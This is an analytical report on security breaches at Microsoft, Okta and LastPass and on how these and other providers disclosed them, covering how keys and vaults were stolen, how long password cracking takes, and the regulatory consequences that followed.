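Each protection that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers, which strongly supports its conclusion that the intrusion was preventable. Other providers had redesigned their sign-in systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Google's researchers later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft. If they are right, the people who attacked Microsoft had been stealing login secrets for more than a decade.

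### How the key got out

Microsoft's explanation of 6 September 2023 went as follows:

1. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump.
2. A software error left the key in the dump, and Microsoft's scans missed it.
3. Employees moved the dump to a network for fixing software faults, which was connected to the internet.
4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network, and copied the dump.

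Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the copying, but called this the most likely route. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised the company's openness but said the explanation raised as many questions as it answered.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realized soon after publication that its explanation was wrong, and acknowledged this to the Board in November. It corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly about its plans to do so. In the correction, Microsoft kept the general idea that someone's mistake let the key out and that the group found it through an engineer's account.

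The best-supported part of the story is that the group got into Microsoft's network through an engineer's account between April and August 2021. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes his computer was infected before the purchase. The intruders looked for documents about sign-in systems, but there is no evidence that they found the key. When the Board reported, Microsoft was still investigating 46 possible explanations for the theft, which had included an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography.

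Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its explanation were "not material". The Board disagreed, with good reason. Microsoft could prevent another leak through a crash dump by fixing how it handles them, but if nobody knows how the key leaked, the same route may still be open, and the group may have taken other keys as well.

### Okta's support contractor in 2022

Okta's first breach came through Sitel, a contractor that handled some of its customer support. In January 2022 Lapsus$, the group that would steal Nvidia's keys the following month, took control of a Sitel engineer's computer. Okta noticed suspicious activity and suspended the engineer's account on 21 January. The public learned of the breach two months later, when Lapsus$ posted screenshots.

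Okta (2022) first put the maximum number of affected customers at 366, counting every customer whose account any Sitel support engineer had opened during a five-day period. After investigating, Okta concluded that the intruders had controlled the computer for only 25 minutes and had opened two customers' accounts, according to The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*. They had used a support tool for basic management tasks. Computer Weekly reported that they could not reset passwords, change settings or log in to any customer's account directly. Okta ended its relationship with Sitel.

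### Session tokens in browser recordings

The second breach, in September and October 2023, did let intruders into customers' accounts. They used stolen session tokens, which keep users logged in and are usually stored in cookies. Anyone who copies a token can act as that user until the session ends, without needing the user's password, phone or security key.

Okta's support staff often asked customers for a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic that helps reproduce a fault. The file can include the session token. The person uploading it is often an administrator, since administrators are the ones who deal with Okta support.

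The intruders entered Okta's support system with the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software. An Okta employee had logged in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop and saved the password there (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). Bradbury, Okta's security chief, thinks the intruders probably got it by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device.

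On 2 October an administrator at the security company BeyondTrust uploaded a recording at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes someone used the session token in it from an IP address in Malaysia. The administrator normally logged in with a strong form of authentication and could open the administration page only from a company-managed device. The device rule blocked the intruder, who instead used Okta's programming interface to create a user account as a back door. BeyondTrust found and disabled the account before the intruder could use it, according to CPO Magazine.

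### Who raised the alarm at Okta

The password manager company 1Password had reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, after an employee received an unexpected e-mail about an administrator report. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. BeyondTrust reported its own attack on 2 October and told Okta that Okta itself was the likely source. A third customer, which Okta doesn't name, complained on 12 October.

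Okta overlooked the theft for two weeks because it searched its support system's logs only for files opened from within a support case. The intruders had opened files from the general file list, which produced a different kind of log entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruders had used. This led Okta to the service account, which it disabled on 17 October.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* says that Cloudflare discovered an attack on its systems on 18 October and notified Okta. In its timeline, Okta says only that it identified Cloudflare as a target the next day.

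The published count then grew:

| Date in 2023 | What Okta said |
|---|---|
| 20 October | A "very small number" of customers affected |
| 3 November | Files from 134 customers accessed, and sessions hijacked at five of them |
| 29 November | Names and e-mail addresses of all users of the main support system taken |

The last two rows describe different kinds of harm, and the number of hijacked sessions didn't rise. Okta found the larger theft by recreating a report that the intruders had downloaded. Its copy was much smaller than theirs until it removed the filters, which made the report list every user of the support system. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) warned that the list could help someone send convincing phishing messages to administrators. The list excluded some US government customers and customers of Okta's Auth0 product, who used other support systems.

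### A master key compared with a support desk

The intruders at Okta had far less reach than Storm-0558. They had to wait for a customer to upload a recording, then use the session token in it before the session ended. Okta says its main sign-in service was unaffected. But the intruders needed only one saved password to get into the support system. As at DigiCert in 2026, they obtained usable credentials from that system without access to any signing key.

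Okta's customers could also notice the intruders more easily, because the intruders acted as administrators in the customers' accounts. Customers can reduce the risk of session theft by deleting session tokens from a recording before uploading it, whereas Microsoft's customers could do nothing to protect its signing key.

Forged and stolen tokens need different defenses. Checking tokens against a database, as Google does, can expose a forged token but not a stolen one, because the provider did issue the stolen token. Tying a token to the user's device or network helps against an attacker who has copied it, but is much weaker against one who has the signing key and can create a token tied to their own device.

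### What Okta changed

Okta blocked personal Google profiles on its work laptops and improved monitoring of its support system. It also offered customers a setting that makes administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network. The setting would probably have stopped the intruder in Malaysia, but it was optional. It also compared only network operators, so an intruder using the same internet provider as the victim could still have passed the check. Okta later added a stricter check of the IP address itself, and let customers grant administrator rights only for as long as someone needs them. By default, administrators' sessions now end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity.

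Stroz Friedberg, a forensics firm hired by Okta, found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported. Okta shared the full findings only with customers and partners. The investigation also relied on records that one victim, BeyondTrust, distrusted. BeyondTrust told TechTarget that the logs it received from Okta were missing some requests it knew it had made.

### What Microsoft changed

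In November 2023 Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft promised to move its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs) and rotate them automatically, with no human access. In its first progress report, in September 2024, Microsoft said it had done this for consumer and business keys in its public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

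Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that April, and Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report give further figures:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that signs tokens | Consumer service moved to "confidential" machines, which also protect data while it is in use; business service still moving | About 95% of the business service's machines moved |
| Business tokens checked with the standard library | 90% | More than 94% |
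| Security logs | Teams adopting a two-year minimum retention period | More than 72% of services using the standard log format |

The remaining few percent could matter a great deal, because if any older signing machine can use the same keys as the others, an intruder needs to compromise only that one. The mailboxes were vulnerable in 2023 because a single service had skipped a check.

Two years of logs might also be too little. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's network from April to August 2021, but Microsoft didn't discover the forgeries until late June 2023, when a two-year limit would already have erased logs from the first months of the intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping such logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It also wanted customers to have six months of access logs at no extra charge, and noted that Microsoft had sold detailed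 logs as an extra "until recently". The percentages for log format don't show how much customers can now see.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which announced the July 2026 report, says that the company has isolated 98.7 percent of the credentials that could let an intruder move from one part of its systems to another, up from about 94 percent in April 2025. It gives no new figure for signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the program's objectives had reached their target and three were close.

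All these figures come from Microsoft, and the announcements cite no outside audit. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which protections the large cloud providers used, and publish the results. Microsoft publishes the public keys that its services accept, so outsiders can partly check the rotation by watching for old keys to disappear, but they can't see where the private keys are or who can use them.

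## The LastPass vault theft and the limits of encryption

In 2022, an intruder copied customers' vaults from LastPass, a password manager company. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, a report by the cryptocurrency-tracking firm TRM Labs, puts the number of vaults at roughly 30 million. Unlike the Microsoft key and the Okta sessions, which intruders could use immediately, the vaults were encrypted, and the intruder couldn't read them. LastPass couldn't read them either, because only the customer has the master password. How well the encryption protected each customer therefore depended mostly on the master password they had chosen.

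The fullest public account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's UK company. The notice relies heavily on what LastPass's lawyers told the ICO. The ICO had no proof that there was only one intruder, so "he" may have been several people.

### From a developer's laptop to an engineer's home

On 11 August 2022 Amazon's cloud service, where LastPass kept its backups, raised an alert because someone using a LastPass developer's account had tried commands the account wasn't allowed to run. The intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop and got past the second-factor check by waiting for the developer to log in, then using the same access. LastPass never found out how the intruder got into the laptop, partly because he had covered his tracks.

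The attacker copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. They contained no customer data but included an encrypted copy of the key that protected the backups. To download and read the backups, he still needed an Amazon access key and the key that would decrypt the backup key. Four senior engineers kept the decryption key in their own work vaults, so LastPass believed the backup key was safe.

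On 12 August, a day after the alert, the intruder broke into the home computer of one of those four engineers. The engineer ran a version of Plex, a program for streaming films, that had a known, serious flaw. The intruder exploited the flaw to install a keylogger, which captured the engineer's master password. LastPass also required a one-time code at login, but the intruder bypassed it with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The engineer had linked his personal and work vaults, a common practice at LastPass, so the one password opened both.

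LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. Two days later the intruder exported the engineer's work vault, presumably including the new keys. According to SecurityWeek, LastPass told customers that the intruder had used information from the first intrusion before its teams finished their resets. The ICO's dates suggest that resetting the access keys faster wouldn't have helped much, since he could read the replacements in the vault.

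Replacing the backup key itself in the first week might have helped a great deal. Alberta OIPC (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, lists the five database copies that the attacker took, the oldest dating from 20 August, nine days after the alert. With a new key in place by then, the attacker's key wouldn't have opened any of the five, though it might still have opened older backups. LastPass instead changed the key as part of a six-week rebuilding project. The copying stopped on 22 September, exactly six weeks after the alert, so the new key may have ended it.

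Amazon's service raised another alert on 15 October. LastPass's security staff sent it to a mailing list left over from when LastPass and its sister company GoTo were one business. Only one person on the list worked for LastPass, and nobody was sure who should investigate. The security operations team didn't learn of the alert until 2 November. LastPass confirmed the theft of the vaults on 15 December, after sending customers a series of notices.

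### What the intruder copied

| Kind of data | Examples | Could he read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted vault fields | User names, passwords, secure notes, saved form entries | Only with the customer's master password |
| Unencrypted vault fields | Addresses of the websites whose passwords the customer had saved | Yes |
| Account records | E-mail and IP addresses, some names, phone numbers and billing addresses | Yes |
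| Company code and documents | Source code, technical documents, some unencrypted company credentials | Yes, as soon as he had copied them |
| Key to the backups | The encrypted copy in the source code | Only after he had taken the decryption key from the engineer's vault |

In the UK alone, he took encrypted vault data belonging to 1,216,107 people and readable e-mail addresses belonging to 1,631,410.

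The website addresses could help the thief choose which vaults to attack, because they showed which customers had accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange and which had saved only passwords for less valuable accounts, such as recipe sites. They would also help someone write a convincing fake e-mail from a customer's bank.

The intruder also got a key to a database of multifactor and federation data, according to Dark Reading's *LastPass DevOps Engineer Targeted for Cloud Decryption Keys in Latest Breach Revelation* (2023). Employees of some business customers use federated login instead of typing a master password, so their vault key has to come from secrets that computers store. The security researcher Wladimir Palant (2023) concluded that the intruder might be able to decrypt those companies' vaults without guessing any passwords.

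### How a master password becomes a key

LastPass encrypts vaults using AES with a 256-bit key, which has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. But the customer's device computes the key from the master password, so a thief can instead guess passwords, compute the key for each one, and check whether it turns the vault into readable text.

The computation, called PBKDF2, is deliberately slow. With P as the master password, s as the user name and c as the iteration count, it works roughly like this:

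$$U_1 = \text{HMAC}(P, s), \quad U_{i+1} = \text{HMAC}(P, U_i), \quad \text{key} = U_1 \oplus U_2 \oplus \dots \oplus U_c$$

HMAC is the mixing function that login tokens also use, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Each step needs the result of the one before, so none can be skipped. In 2022 the default was 100,100 steps. These take a customer's laptop a fraction of a second at each login, but a thief has to repeat them for every guess.

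Including the user name makes the same master password produce a different key for each customer. A thief therefore has to compute each guess anew for each of the 30 million vaults.

The device then hashes the key once more and sends only the result to LastPass, which uses it to check the login.

### How long a guess takes

A thief needs on average half of the possible guesses to find a password. If N is the number of possible passwords, c the iteration count and R the number of iterations the thief's equipment can perform per second, then

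$$\text{average time} = \frac{N}{2} \times \frac{c}{R}$$

*NVIDIA RTX 4090 Benchmark HC 7.0.0* (2025) reports that one RTX 4090 gaming card tested 80,188 LastPass passwords a second at the 2022 default, which makes R about 8 billion. The newer RTX 5090 is about a third faster. Gaming cards are a fair yardstick because the RTX 5090 outperformed two far more expensive AI chips in the tests described in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*.

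Suppose a customer's master password is CoffeeTiger87!, made of two common words, a two-digit number and a symbol. If the thief's list has 20,000 words and ten symbols, there are 20,000 × 20,000 × 100 × 10 passwords of this form, or 400 billion. On average, the thief finds the right one after trying half of them, or 200 billion. At 100,100 iterations per guess, the card performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ iterations, which takes 29 days.

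The table gives the average time one RTX 4090 takes to crack four kinds of password. The 5,000 column uses an older default iteration count, and the 600,000 column uses the current one.

| Master password | 500 iterations | 5,000 | 100,100 | 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a list of a billion leaked passwords | 31 seconds | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Two words, a number and a symbol | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 29 days | 6 months |
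| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | 1 day | 10 days | 7 months | 3 years |
| Twelve random lower-case letters and digits | 4,700 years | 47,000 years | 940,000 years | 5.6 million years |

The password matters much more than the iteration count. CoffeeTiger87! has 14 characters, more than the random password in the last row, but a thief who tries common patterns first will find it within weeks.

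LastPass told customers that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" if they had kept to its default settings. Palant (2022) calculated 4.5 million years for an older graphics card but about 860,000 for an RTX 4090. The lower figure hardly matters to someone with a random password, since even a thousand cards would need centuries. The more serious problem with the claim is that requiring twelve characters doesn't make people choose them at random.

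Many customers weren't on the default settings either. LastPass raised the default iteration count from 5,000 in 2018, but Palant found that it hadn't updated existing accounts, even though he had raised the issue with the company in February 2018. Some customers reported counts of 500, or even 1. The oldest accounts were therefore often the easiest to attack.

At an illustrative rental price of 50 cents an hour per card, cracking CoffeeTiger87! would cost a thief about $350 at the 2022 default and $17 at 5,000 iterations. Doing the same for all 30 million vaults at the default would cost about $10 billion. But the thief can use the unencrypted website addresses to choose which vaults to try, and $350 is cheap for one that may contain the key to $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

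### Why a new master password doesn't help

The thief's copy stays as it was in August or September 2022, so the old master password still opens it even if the user has since changed it. Raising the iteration count doesn't affect that copy either, and neither does adding a second factor to the LastPass account, because the thief works on the file without logging in to LastPass.

Someone with 200 saved logins therefore had to change 200 passwords, beginning with e-mail and banking. A second factor on those sites would help in the meantime, because the thief would need more than the saved password.

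Many people had saved a seed phrase in their vaults. This is the list of words from which a cryptocurrency wallet computes its private keys, and it is unrelated to the seeds in login tokens. Anyone with the phrase can spend the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. The phrase can't be changed, so the owner has to move everything to a new wallet before the thief cracks the vault. A thief can do that by guessing likely master passwords. Guessing doesn't work on a file encrypted under a random key, as a copy of AI model weights could be, because every key is equally likely and there are too many to try.

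### Did the cryptocurrency thefts come from cracked vaults?

People began reporting unexplained thefts soon after the breach. MakeUseOf mentions a class action in the United States over an alleged loss of $53,000 in Bitcoin. One such loss is weak evidence that thieves decrypted a stolen vault, since they also get wallet keys through malware and phishing.

The first good evidence came from Taylor Monahan of the wallet company MetaMask and the researcher Nick Bax. Krebs on Security reported in September 2023 that they had identified more than 150 victims who had together lost over $35 million. Most of the victims were careful people with none of the usual signs of an attack, such as a hijacked phone number. Nearly all had once saved a seed phrase in LastPass.

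That alone could mislead, because LastPass was popular and people who had used it were more likely to come forward once the theory was public. Monahan found stronger evidence in victims who had several wallets and lost only those whose phrases they had kept in LastPass. Malware on a victim's computer would be unlikely to pick out exactly those wallets.

The thefts continued. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT counted $12.38 million taken from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024. TRM Labs traced about $28 million that thieves laundered in late 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million from a wave it identified in September 2025. ZachXBT's figure probably overlaps with TRM's, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

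TRM found that the thieves had loaded the stolen Bitcoin keys into the same wallet software, which gave the transactions similar traits. The thieves quickly exchanged other currencies for Bitcoin, then sent the money through Wasabi, a service that mixes many people's payments to hide where each one goes. TRM matched a group of withdrawals to the deposits by comparing their amounts and times. Much of the money ended up at Russian exchanges that criminals often use.

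This is decent evidence that the same people, or people working closely together, laundered the money from many thefts, and that they had ties to Russia. It is much weaker evidence of a link to LastPass, because TRM asserts that the thieves had cracked vaults but doesn't explain how it connected the victims to the company. TRM also sells tracing software, so it has an interest in showing that mixing services don't work. It doesn't claim to know who broke into LastPass.

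The US government has made the strongest official claim. In March 2025, federal prosecutors in California applied to keep about $24 million in cryptocurrency recovered from a theft of about $150 million from one person in January 2024. Their complaint didn't name LastPass but clearly meant it when describing a password manager that was breached twice in 2022. Agents believed that the thieves had used a secret from the victim's stolen vault, and that the same attackers had robbed others in the same way. But the complaint gives only the government's side, and prosecutors filed it to justify keeping the money rather than to convict anyone of cracking a vault.

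LastPass replied that it had worked closely with law enforcement, which had shown it no conclusive evidence connecting any cryptocurrency theft to the breach. Customers were suing the company at the time, so it had good reason to say this. The reply also doesn't rule out a connection, because there could be strong but inconclusive evidence, or evidence that the authorities hadn't shared with LastPass.

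The cracking times fit the theory. A thief who started with the weakest passwords and the lowest iteration counts would open some vaults within days and others over several years, and the thefts roughly follow that pattern. Stolen vaults probably led to many of the thefts, but nobody outside the investigations can say how many, and it is hard to rule out another cause for any single victim.

A better test is to compare wallets by when customers saved their phrases. The newest stolen database copy dates from 16 September 2022, so the thief shouldn't have any phrase saved after that day. If victims lost wallets whose phrases they had saved before that date but kept those whose phrases they had saved afterwards, it would be hard to blame anything except the stolen copies.

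### The British fine

On 20 November 2025 the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half of the £2.7 million it had proposed in May. It found that LastPass had let employees open their work vaults on personal devices, such as the engineer's home computer, even if those vaults contained the keys to the customer backups. LastPass had also let employees link their personal and work vaults under one master password. In its announcement of the fine, the regulator advised other organizations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they find a risk (ICO, 2025).

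The ICO avoided overstating what better rules would have achieved. The first intrusion began on a company laptop, so company devices can be compromised too. Even if the engineer had kept his vaults separate, the keylogger would still have captured the work password the next time he typed it. The rule about devices would have helped more, because the engineer would not have opened the work vault on a computer running an outdated film-streaming program.

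LastPass banned its own employees from linking personal vaults to company ones in May 2023 and finished giving them company phones at the end of 2024. When the ICO issued its notice, LastPass's business customers could still recommend or even require that their employees link the two.

The fine was about 75 pence per affected person in the UK. It was low mainly because the ICO rated the failings as having a "low degree of seriousness". The ICO left the 1.2 million stolen vaults out of that assessment because they were encrypted, and said it had seen no evidence that anyone had read one or that customers had suffered material harm.

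This reasoning is only partly convincing. The ICO gave LastPass credit for its encryption, which was fair for customers with strong passwords. But if a customer had a leaked password and 5,000 iterations, the thief could break the encryption in about five minutes. The ICO also had little chance of finding evidence of cracking, because the thief would crack the vaults on his own computer. If the American investigators are right, the theft did far more damage than the ICO assumed when it set the fine.

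### When the server itself attacks

The LastPass intruder copied backups but, as far as anyone knows, never controlled the servers that customers' devices connect to. An intruder who controlled those servers could change what they send and might not have to guess passwords.

Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, tested what an intruder who controlled the server could do to three password managers. All three advertise "zero knowledge" encryption, meaning that the company can't see what is in a vault. The researchers found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, seven on LastPass and six on Dashlane, and built a working demonstration of each. Most of the attacks let the server recover passwords.

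A malicious server can remove the protection of the iteration count by sending the customer's program a very low one. LastPass's program got the count from the server and had no way to detect a change. At the next login, the program would compute its login hash with the low count, and the server could then test each guess against that hash with very little computation. By the formula above, one graphics card would find CoffeeTiger87! in about 25 seconds instead of 29 days.

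Another attack exploits password resets. An employer may want to recover the vault of an employee who has forgotten the master password, so the employee's program encrypts a copy of the vault key with the employer's public key. The program gets that public key from the server without checking whose it is, so a malicious server can supply its own and decrypt the copy. Sharing passwords with colleagues is vulnerable to the same attack. Websites use certificates to solve this problem, but the password managers had no equivalent.

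Another attack uses the small logo that the program shows next to each saved login. The program requests the logo using the saved website address. If the server replaces the encrypted address with an encrypted password, the program decrypts the password and sends it out in the logo request. This works because the program uses the same key for both fields and doesn't check which field a piece of data belongs to.

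Some of the attacks are much more practical than others. Several of those on LastPass and Bitwarden require only one login or that the customer open the vault once. Most of those on Dashlane require at least 10,000 synchronizations with the victim's device, which would take a long time in normal use.

All of them require control of the server, and one vendor rated the risk as medium to low for that reason, according to heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers*. The site also reported that the vendors had apparently fixed many of the flaws long before. LastPass told the researchers that its designs don't assume a malicious server and that it relies on other controls to reduce the risk. This is a defensible way to run a service, but it doesn't match the company's advertised promise that not even LastPass can access a customer's data.

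1Password wasn't among the three, but a customer called Fedup asked about the research on the company's forum, in a post titled *ETH Zürich paper concerns*. The company replied that it had found no attacks beyond the kinds its published design document already describes. Some of the weaknesses may therefore apply to 1Password too, but the company had told customers about them in advance.

Scarlata and colleagues left out the simplest attack, in which the customer installs a program that sends the master password straight to the server, reasoning that a signed copy would prove the vendor's misconduct. That would discourage a vendor, but not an intruder like the one at SolarWinds, who had no reputation to protect and got the vendor to sign the malicious code unknowingly.

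## How late and how little breached providers told customers

On 22 December 2022, four months after the intruder got the keys to its backups, LastPass told customers that he had copied their vaults. It had already sent them three notices about the break-in, none of which gave them a reason to change their saved passwords.

A provider can announce a breach quickly but give customers no information they can act on. The table therefore lists the first public notice separately from the first adequate one. A notice is adequate if it tells customers enough to know which secrets to replace.

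| Provider | First intrusion | Detection | Who detected it | First public notice | First adequate notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3 March 2011 | 8 March | An RSA administrator | 17 March | 6 June, by implication |
| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | 19 July | DigiNotar's own test | 28 August, by a Gmail user; 30 August, by the company | 3 September, from the Dutch government |
| SolarWinds | 4 September 2019 | 12 December 2020 | FireEye, a customer | 13 December | 13 December, from CISA |
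| LastPass | By 11 August 2022 | 11 August (source code); 2 November (backups) | Automatic alerts from Amazon | 25 August | 22 December; 1 March 2023 for some businesses |
| Okta | 28 September 2023 | 13–17 October | Customers, including 1Password and BeyondTrust | 20 October | 20 October, for the customers Okta had contacted |
| Microsoft | 2021 (network, by its own account); May 2023 (mailboxes) | 15–16 June 2023 | US State Department | 11 July | Not needed, since Microsoft replaced its own key |
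| DigiCert | 2 April 2026 | 3 April (first machine); 14 April (second) | DigiCert; then outside researchers | Late April | By 6 May, with a list of certificates |

Customers noticed three of the seven breaches before the provider did. The last column is the most debatable, especially for RSA, which never publicly confirmed that the thieves had taken seeds.

### RSA's two letters

RSA announced the theft in an open letter from Coviello, which EMC also filed with the SEC. RSA said it was confident that the stolen information didn't enable a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but that it could "reduce the effectiveness" of a customer's login system as part of a broader attack.

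The first claim is defensible if a direct attack means one that uses only the stolen data. But thieves can get the rest of what they need from one infected computer, and the token then offers no protection against them, so "reduce the effectiveness" greatly understated the risk.

Along with the letter, EMC filed RSA's note to customers, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*. The note urged immediate action and made nine recommendations, the first being to pay more attention to security on social media. Others concerned strong PINs, suspicious e-mails and software patches. None mentioned replacing tokens, so a customer who followed all nine would still have relied on the same seeds.

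RSA also published a list of questions and answers, which Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, points out included the question of whether the thieves had taken the customer's token records. RSA replied only that an attacker would need further information, which the customer held. This answer also fits a partial theft or an encrypted file, so it doesn't prove Carr's conclusion that the thieves had taken everything RSA had. But RSA would surely have told customers if it had known that the records were safe, so they had good reason to assume the worst.

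Coviello confirmed in a letter of 6 June that the intruders had used RSA's data in "an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed Martin. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) reprints the letter in full. He was repeating a phrase from the March letter, which made the attack sound like something RSA had already warned about. He also disclosed that RSA had been replacing tokens early for defense companies because it suspected that the thieves wanted defense secrets. The March letter had not mentioned the suspicion or the replacements.

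Coviello still didn't call the old tokens unsafe. He said RSA had widened its replacement offer because recent attacks, most of them unrelated to RSA, might have lowered customers' "risk tolerance". IEEE Spectrum's *RSA Tries to Quell Customer Anger by Offering New Security Tokens* mocked this as a way of saying that customers no longer believed RSA's reassurances. The letter was adequate because a company that used SecurID on its own network could work out that it should accept the offer.

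Large customers could ask for more information. In Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 117*, Curry recalls addressing 600 people at Walmart and spending five hours at a whiteboard. He and Castignola held hundreds of such conversations, some apparently under nondisclosure agreements. It isn't known how much these customers learned about the seeds, but they could at least question someone who had seen the evidence.

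### DigiNotar's silence

DigiNotar found forged certificates on 19 July 2011, revoked the ones it could identify and told no public authority. Nothing suggests that it planned to say anything later. It admitted the July break-in on 30 August, two days after the Gmail user's post. By then, Google and two governments' security teams knew about one of the certificates.

EU law did not require DigiNotar to report its breach. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that only telecommunications companies had to report breaches at the time.

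RSA's managers considered silence too. Curry recalls in Malicious Life that at a meeting on 16 March, one of them said no law or contract required the company to say anything. Coviello swore and overruled him, and RSA published its letter 21 hours after it confirmed the theft. The story makes the people who tell it look good, but RSA did publish promptly, even though it didn't know whether the thieves could read the data.

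### How the LastPass and Okta notices changed

LastPass sent out five main notices in just over six months.

| Date | What LastPass told customers | What the intruder had done |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2022 | Someone had taken source code. There was no sign of access to vaults, and customers didn't need to do anything. | Exported the engineer's vault five days earlier |
| 15 September | The investigation was complete. The intruder had been active for only four days in August. | Was still copying backups |
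| 30 November | Someone had used information from August to reach some customer data. Passwords were still safely encrypted. | Had stopped copying two months earlier |
| 22 December | The intruder had copied the vaults. Customers on the default settings didn't need to do anything. | |
| 1 March 2023 | A full list of the stolen data, with separate advice for individuals and businesses. | |

The September notice was the worst of the five. LastPass presumably believed its statement that the investigation was complete, but the newest database copy that the intruder took dates from the following day. An investigator who finds no sign of an intruder may be looking in the wrong place, and customers had no way to tell whether that had happened.

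The December notice was adequate by the test used here, because it disclosed that the vaults had been stolen. Its advice was poor, because a customer on the default settings could still have had a guessable master password and needed to change every saved password.

Okta's count grew in a similar way in 2023, from a "very small number" of customers to every user of its main support system. On 20 October, Okta told customers that it had already contacted everyone affected and that nobody else's support records were involved. It admitted on 29 November that this was wrong. But the later discovery concerned names and e-mail addresses, which customers can't replace. By Okta's account, the people who needed to end a stolen session had heard from the company in October.

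### Why providers hold back

A provider's best reason for saying little is that it doesn't know much yet. RSA couldn't tell whether the thieves had the decryption key. Okta didn't have a full report on the Sitel break-in until March 2022, two months after it happened, although it later admitted it should have pressed its contractor harder in January. A provider that publishes a guess may have to retract it, as Microsoft did with its crash dump explanation.

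A provider that is unsure how far a breach reaches should tell customers what it doesn't know rather than reassure them. FireEye announced its own breach on 8 December 2020, before it knew how the intruders had got in. RSA could have written that it didn't know whether the seeds were safe, and that customers with valuable secrets should plan to replace their tokens.

Police may also ask a victim to keep quiet while they track an intruder. RSA said in March that it was working with the authorities, but didn't give this as a reason for its wording.

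Coviello also justified withholding details by saying that full disclosure would have shown the attackers how to carry out further attacks, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in Darknet's *RSA Finally Admits 40 Million SecurID Tokens Have Been Compromised* (2011). The article argued that the attackers evidently knew what to do anyway. That is a strong objection to keeping quiet about the seeds, since the thieves could examine the file themselves, but a weaker one for other details. If the file was encrypted, for example, describing how RSA stored the key would have helped them look for it, and Curry believes that they did come back for it in April. RSA could still have advised customers to replace their tokens.

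RSA also had too few tokens to supply every customer at once. If it had told them all in March to replace their tokens, banks and retailers would have competed with arms manufacturers for the first deliveries. Bobby Kuzma, the supplier who was moving customers to Cryptocard, told eWeek that RSA should have replaced the tokens immediately, which it couldn't have done. But he also argued that RSA had a duty to disclose material defects, and the shortage of replacements is not a reason to reject that argument.

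### When an earlier warning would have helped

DigiNotar's silence probably did the most harm. Browser makers began blocking its certificates within days of the Gmail user's post. If DigiNotar had told them about the breach on 19 July and they had acted as quickly, they would have finished blocking the certificates before the mass interception began on 4 August.

They might not have gone that far. Mozilla had dealt with the Comodo breach by blocking nine serial numbers, and DigiNotar's list didn't include the Google certificate. But browser makers would probably have asked how DigiNotar knew its list was complete, and Fox-IT took only about three days to discover that the intruder had also reached the government server. ENISA concluded that prompt reporting would have limited the damage considerably, which seems right. It also repeated Hypponen's claim that activists had died because of the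 delay, but didn't identify any.

LastPass sent its December notice 124 days after the export of the engineer's vault and seven days after confirming the theft of customers' vaults. Most of the delay came from not noticing the copying, and another 18 days from an alert that went to an old mailing list. In 124 days, one graphics card could try every password like CoffeeTiger87! twice. The advice that most customers needn't do anything may have harmed them more than the delay, because thieves were apparently still emptying wallets in 2025.

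BeyondTrust told Okta on 2 October that Okta itself was the likely source of the attack, and on 18 October Cloudflare found intruders using a session stolen from Okta. In those 16 days, Okta could have asked every customer who had recently uploaded a browser recording to log out their administrators. Okta had only a suspicion, but logging out administrators takes minutes, so a false alarm would have caused its customers very little trouble.

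The case against RSA is weaker than it looks. Lockheed Martin was in the group that RSA had advised from the start to replace its tokens, so a franker public letter might not have got it new tokens sooner. Other companies could have added a check to remote logins or switched off remote logins. No attack on a company outside the defense industry has come to light, so these other companies were probably lucky.

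Microsoft's customers could have done little with an earlier notice except search their logs, and most didn't have the logs they needed. DigiCert's certificate revocations mattered more than its announcement, because the people at risk were Windows users who didn't know about the support portal.

### The duties that followed

Since July 2016, EU law has required trust service providers, including certificate authorities, to report a significant breach to their national supervisor within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In October 2024 that duty moved into the NIS2 directive, which also covers cloud providers and other companies classed as essential or important. Most of these companies must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Trust service providers have only 24 hours to send the fuller notification if the incident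 affects their trust services.

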